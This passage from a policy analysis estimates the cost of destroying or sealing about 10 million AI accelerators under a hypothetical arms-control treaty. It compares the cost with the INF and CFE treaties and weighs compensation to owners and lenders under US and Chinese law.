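Forethought also shows that the effect of destroying chips depends heavily on which chips are exempt. Plan A lets countries keep their pre-treaty chips in "cold storage", exempt from the threatened destruction. By 2040, in its scenario, China would have more than half as much active computing power as the United States. If both sides then destroyed their active data centres, only the stored chips would remain, and Forethought calculates that China's computing power would drop from half of the American level to a tenth. China would know this in advance, which makes it less likely to agree to the destruction or to carry it out.

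Two rules from the older treaties would transfer with little change. The INF Treaty required each side to withdraw its missiles in complete military units, and a chip treaty could require owners to clear one whole building at a time, so that inspectors would see an empty hall at the end of each stage. The CFE Treaty set reduction percentages for each class of weapon, and the same rule would stop a state from destroying its weakest chips first, provided that the classes were based on computing power and memory.

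A third option is to set ceilings, as the CFE Treaty did, rather than go to zero, as the INF Treaty did. The members could leave each side a monitored reserve several times larger than anything its rival could plausibly have hidden. If each side kept 2 million H100-equivalents, for example, a secret stock of 660,000 would add a third to one side's total. That would be a serious violation, but it would not decide who had the most powerful AI. Under this rule, the United States would give up about 86 percent of its stock, while China would give up nothing because it started with about 2 million, including smuggled chips.

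## What would destroying accelerators cost, and who would bear it?

Nearly all the cost of destroying accelerators would be the value of the accelerators. Shredding 10 million of them would probably cost between $500 million and $2 billion, and inspecting the work would cost a little over $1 billion. The 10 million chips are worth between $100 billion and $310 billion. Most belong to companies, some of which borrowed heavily to buy them, so a government that agreed to destroy them would have to decide what it owed the owners and their lenders.

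### Shredding and inspecting

There is no established price for destroying an AI accelerator in front of inspectors, but similar work allows a rough estimate. Firms that shred hard drives typically charge $5 to $20 a drive. An accelerator module weighs about three times as much, which suggests $15 to $60. Removing the modules would cost $20 each if two technicians, each costing $80 an hour, took an hour to remove eight. If removal, transport and fine shredding together cost $50 a module, destroying 10 million chips would cost $500 million.

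The Pershing missile gives a high estimate, because no other weapon in either treaty is known to have cost as much to destroy. The US Army spent about $42,000 per tonne of missile, or about $105,000 at today's consumer prices, which are roughly two and a half times those of 1990. At that rate, destroying 20,000 tonnes of modules would cost $2.1 billion, or $210 per module. The true cost should be much closer to $50 per module, because most of the Pershing's cost came from burning rocket fuel and flying the stages home.

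The Congressional Budget Office's figures for visits to Soviet elimination sites put the cost of inspection at $700 to $760 per inspector per day on site, including flights, preparation and rest, or about $1,800 to $1,900 in today's money. Keeping ten inspectors at each of 28 sites for three years would take about 307,000 inspector-days and cost around $570 million. Krass notes that hosting an inspection generally costs more than carrying one out, because the host has to protect its secrets from visitors it assumes are trained intelligence officers. A data centre full of customers' files would need at least as much care as a missile base, so the total for inspectors and hosts would be at least $1.1 billion.

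Other verification costs are harder to pin down:

- **Searches for hidden chips.** Short-notice INF inspections of Soviet bases cost the United States an average of $60,000 each, or about $150,000 today. A thousand such visits to suspected data centres would cost $150 million, not counting the intelligence work needed to choose them.
- **Research.** Krass reports that American spending on verification research for all treaties rose from $83 million in 1986 to $260 million in 1991, which is about $620 million a year at today's prices. Much of that paid for equipment that a chip treaty would not need, but inspectors would still need reliable tests for fake chips.

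### What the chips are worth

The $310 billion figure uses about $31,000 per H100, the mid-2025 price in If Anyone Builds It. The price had not fallen by August 2026, when IntuitionLabs, which compiles prices from other guides, put a new eight-chip H100 server at $250,000 to $320,000, or $31,000 to $40,000 a chip.

But the average accelerator is cheaper than an H100. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $263.5 billion between February 2022 and October 2025. Nvidia sold about 9.5 million accelerators in that period, so buyers paid an average of about $28,000 each. Amazon and Google pay far less for chips they design themselves. In Epoch AI's data, Amazon's Trainium2 provides more than four times as much computing power per dollar as the H100. It has about two-thirds of an H100's computing power, so it must cost about 15 percent as much.

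If accelerators from the other designers cost $6,000 on average, a guess that allows for AMD's higher prices, then the average accelerator cost about $16,000 when new, and ten million cost about $160 billion.

AI accelerators have not recently lost value as quickly as used computers normally do. 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%*, a Taiwanese report, says the data company Silicon Data values a used B200 at 58 percent more than its launch price a year earlier. It attributes the rise to scarce supply and strong demand. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, says the H100 has lost less than half its price in four years and the older A100 is down to 25 percent of its price.

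The table applies these figures to what buyers paid Nvidia. It treats sales in fiscal 2023 as A100s, in 2024 and 2025 as H100s that have kept 55 percent of their price, and in 2026 as B200s. The last column instead writes off each year's chips evenly over six years, a common accounting method. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Paid by buyers | Value at used prices, September 2026 | Value after six-year write-off |
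|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 38.9 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| 2025 | 102.3 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| 2026, first three quarters | 111.0 | 175.4 | 87.1 |
| Total | 263.5 | 255.9 | 174.2 |

At September's prices, Nvidia's chips were worth 97 percent of what buyers had paid for them, because gains on the newest chips nearly offset losses on the older ones. The accounting method gives 66 percent. If these percentages also apply to other designers' chips, 10 million average accelerators are worth between $105 billion and $155 billion.

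The 97 percent figure is probably too high, because some of the chips Nvidia sold in its 2026 fiscal year were older models. The used market is also small. Laurent (2026) warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that published figures are asking prices and ranges from individual sellers, not a market-wide price.

Rental price figures also vary. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing B200 rents up 120 percent since January 2026, while Silicon Data's index rose 30 percent by mid-September. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the H100's mid-October rental price as $2.74 an hour in completed deals and $3.53 in advertisements.

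The value also depends heavily on the date. Used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024 and then dropped sharply, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry warned that big technology companies were writing off their chips too slowly, which would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reported. Prices have since moved contrary to his warning, but Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a glut or a new generation of better chips could still make used prices collapse.

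A treaty would change chip prices. Banning large training runs would lower them by reducing demand, but destroying a third of the stock and closing the factories would make the remaining chips more expensive. Something like the second case has already happened in China, where the price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, according to James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

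Replacing the chips later would cost about as much as they are worth now. Ten million average accelerators have the computing power of about 3.4 million B200s. At IntuitionLabs' price of $400,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, those B200s would cost $170 billion to $215 billion, if factories were still making them.

### How the bill compares with the treaties'

The table converts the costs of the two older treaties to today's prices, with the American share standing in for each.

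| | Destruction | Inspection | What the owner gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, US costs | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion over 13 years | Nothing it wanted to keep, and it saved on upkeep |
| CFE Treaty, US costs for three years | Over $0.3 billion, with inspection | Included in destruction | Little for the United States, possible sales for others |
| 10 million accelerators | $0.5–2.1 billion | At least $1.1 billion | $105–310 billion |

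Destruction and inspection together would account for about 1 to 3 percent of the cost of a chip treaty. Under the INF Treaty they were the whole cost, and savings from smaller military budgets more than covered them. Ukraine and Germany sought cheaper ways to destroy their tanks, but cheaper ways to destroy chips would cut the total cost by no more than 2 percent, even if shredding were free.

Upkeep savings would not help much either. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so switching it off would save roughly $500 a year in electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting it out for every hour of the year would bring in $24,000 at the October price. The rent also has to cover the building, network and staff, but a large gap remains after those costs.

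### Companies, lenders and tenants

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing power, and they could absorb a loss better than anyone else. Smaller cloud companies known as neoclouds are in a weaker position because, Tom's Hardware reports, they use their accelerators as loan collateral. Asianet Newsable reports that SpaceX recently secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs.

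Loan contracts would be one of the first obstacles. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that credit agreements at three neoclouds, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, prevent the companies from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Destroying the servers would probably also breach those agreements. A government order might excuse the company, but the lender would still lose its collateral. If several neoclouds defaulted at once, some of the cost would fall on the banks and funds that lent to them.

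Companies that rent accelerators would also lose. OpenAI rents nearly all the computing power it uses, and Microsoft provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. A treaty would need to state whether destroying the chips would end those contracts.

### What American law would require

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this covers movable goods as well as land. Signing a treaty would not remove the duty to compensate owners, since a plurality of the Court reasoned in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override the Constitution.

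Compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. It does not cover lost profits. Courts generally disregard price changes that the government's own project caused, so owners could not claim a higher price because the treaty had made accelerators scarce, and the government could not pay less because its announcement of the treaty had made prices crash.

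Lenders would also have claims to compensation. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government wiped out suppliers' legal claims on unfinished Navy boats by taking the boats over, and the Supreme Court ruled that it had to compensate the suppliers. Owners and lenders would have to divide the compensation between them.

The government would have a serious argument for paying nothing, because courts have sometimes let governments destroy dangerous property without compensation:

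- In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered a landowner to cut down ornamental cedars that carried a disease fatal to apple trees. The Supreme Court upheld the order, although the state paid nothing for the trees.
- In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Army had blown up oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Court ruled that the companies were owed nothing for the terminals.
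- When the government banned bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly, in 2018, it ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in. A federal appeals court refused compensation in 2021 because the law had already banned machine guns when the owners bought them.

These cases apply imperfectly to chips. No law now forbids owning an accelerator, and the danger would come from what some people do with the chips, whereas the cedars were themselves infectious. The government's case would be stronger if it could show that the chips posed an immediate danger, but that would be hard to argue under a treaty that left two-thirds of the accelerators running. Lawsuits would take years, so Congress would probably set a payment in advance to avoid them.

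### What Chinese law would require

Since 2004, China's constitution has allowed the state to expropriate private property in the public interest if it pays compensation. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires "fair and reasonable" compensation for movable property as well as land. Neither text requires the state to pay market value. Chinese courts also cannot strike down a law for breaching the constitution, so an owner who objected to the amount would have few ways to challenge it.

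Ownership would also make Beijing's task easier. State-owned companies, including the big telecoms operators, have some of the country's accelerators, and the state could order them to give these up and absorb the loss. Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would have stronger claims to compensation, but they depend on the government's goodwill. Owners of smuggled chips might find it awkward to claim anything.

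As a result, the same treaty could cost Washington far more public money per chip than Beijing. If both countries destroyed equal percentages of their stocks, American owners would bear more than 70 percent of the loss, roughly $75–110 billion of the $105–155 billion total. American negotiators might ask for a smaller percentage cut to compensate. China could reply that it had fewer chips at the start and that how the United States compensates its own companies is not China's concern.

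### Compensate, compel or tax

A government has three basic options. The first is to buy the chips, which would be quick and would make owners more willing to declare them. If the payment is close to what a smuggler would offer, hiding a chip is hardly worth the risk. But taxpayers would be paying some of the richest companies in the world for assets that some critics think are overvalued.

A government can also order the destruction and pay nothing. That costs the treasury little at first, but it gives every owner a reason to hide chips, and in the United States it would invite claims worth tens of billions of dollars.

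Taxing the surviving chips would spread the loss. If about 28 million accelerators exist and 10 million are destroyed, raising $160 billion for compensation from the other 18 million would take about $8,900 a chip, or just under $3,000 a year for three years. The yearly charge would be about an eighth of what an H100 would earn in a year of continuous rental. The surviving chips would probably rise in value as the stock shrank, so their owners would be paying out of a gain from the treaty. Charging by computing power would be fairer than charging by chip, because an Nvidia H20 earns far less than a B200.

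The price could follow a formula the industry already uses. CoreWeave's lenders value its GPUs by depreciating them evenly to zero over six years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Under that formula, the owner of a two-year-old chip would receive two-thirds of its original price, regardless of its market value. Owners of B200s would object, because Silicon Data's figures suggest their chips are worth about twice what they would receive.

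### Sealed storage instead

A treaty could instead require the chips to be switched off and locked up. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let owners keep legal title to monitored chips, including any that inspectors had ordered shut down.

Storage would cost little to run, at around $535 million a year. Monitoring the INF factories cost the United States about $16 million a year per factory at today's prices, so monitoring 28 storage sites at that rate would cost about $460 million a year. Ten million chips in eight-chip servers, with four servers to a pallet, would need about 310,000 pallet spaces, which would cost about $75 million a year at an assumed $20 a month each. The cumulative cost of storage would exceed the one-time cost of shredding and inspection in three to six years. Using fewer, larger sites would cost less.

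The chips would also last. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the physical life of a GPU at seven to nine years and notes that Google was retiring its last P100s nine years after the model's launch, though they still worked. At one American research cluster, technicians replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. Those rates come from only six failed cards, but even several times as many failures would leave most stored chips usable.

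Whether a stored chip would still be worth using depends on whether factories keep making newer ones. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* warns that long storage destroys a chip's resale value because newer chips keep arriving. HOBI wrote the post for owners deciding when to sell, so it has a reason to stress this, but the logic is sound while production continues. If the treaty closed the factories, stored chips could hold their value for years, and a government would be more tempted to take them back.

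Storing chips instead of destroying them would still raise the compensation problem under American law. When the government temporarily takes physical control of property, it usually owes the owner a market rent, as the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), a case about the Army's takeover of a laundry in Omaha. An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour would earn back its $31,000 purchase price in 16 months of continuous use. The rent for a bare, unplugged chip would be much lower, but over a decade the government could still pay more to store a chip than to buy it.

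A government might do better to leave the chips sealed in their owners' buildings and only forbid their use. Courts judge such restrictions case by case, weighing the owner's loss against the public purpose, and owners often lose. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. A ban with no end date would be harder to defend.

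The strongest argument for destruction is the time it would give other countries to react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing AI chips might let a country that broke their proposed agreement build a dangerous system too quickly for others to stop it. If the chips and the supply chain were both gone, they estimate, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But if the factories survived, destroying the chips would give little more time than sealing them. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring instead because it was more politically realistic and kept existing AI services available.

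Storage is better than destruction when governments are unsure that they want the cuts to be permanent. They could later return the chips to permitted work, and undoing a mistaken treaty would not cost $100 billion. But if relations broke down, each side would have a large sealed stock and would fear that the other would open its store first. That fear would be worst if one side's store were much larger. Making the stores equal would reduce it, but would require the United States to destroy some of its chips.

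States could also use both methods, sealing the chips at once and then destroying them in stages as each side grew more confident in the other's declarations. Compensation would come due gradually, and owners would know from the start that they were unlikely to get their chips back.

### Who would plead poverty

No state could argue very convincingly that it cannot afford to destroy its accelerators. A country with 100,000 of them would pay $5 million to $21 million to shred them. That is less than the $33 million, not adjusted for inflation, that Belarus requested in the 1990s, when it said it could not afford to cut up its tanks.

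Compensating the owners at $16,000 to $31,000 a chip would cost the same country $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion. That would be painful for a middle-income country such as Malaysia, which has attracted large foreign data centres. Its government would be paying American or Chinese companies, which might be able to sue under investment treaties if it did not pay. It could reasonably argue that the companies' home countries should pay instead.

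Companies would make the most convincing pleas of hardship. A neocloud that had borrowed money and lost its chips would be bankrupt within months, and its government would have to decide whether to rescue it. The company might refuse to cooperate until someone paid, as Belarus did.

History gives little reason to expect generous funding. Belarus received only a fraction of the money it asked for, and Krass reports that funding for International Atomic Energy Agency inspections had barely grown since 1984, although the number of sites to cover kept rising. In 1995 official auditors warned that the United States would be unable to meet its obligations under all the arms agreements then planned.

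The inspection costs, at least, are small enough for states to share. They would total about $400 million a year, a little less than the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget. If states paid in proportion to their computing power, the United States would pay more than 70 percent. It might accept that in exchange for more say in how inspectors worked, though other members would object.

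A fund for destruction or compensation should pay for each chip after inspectors have signed for it. This would discourage a state from stopping halfway to seek more money, as Belarus did. A poor state, however, would need a loan to set up its sites. The treaty would also have to ban exports to non-members, because an accelerator is far easier to ship than a surplus tank and has more eager buyers.
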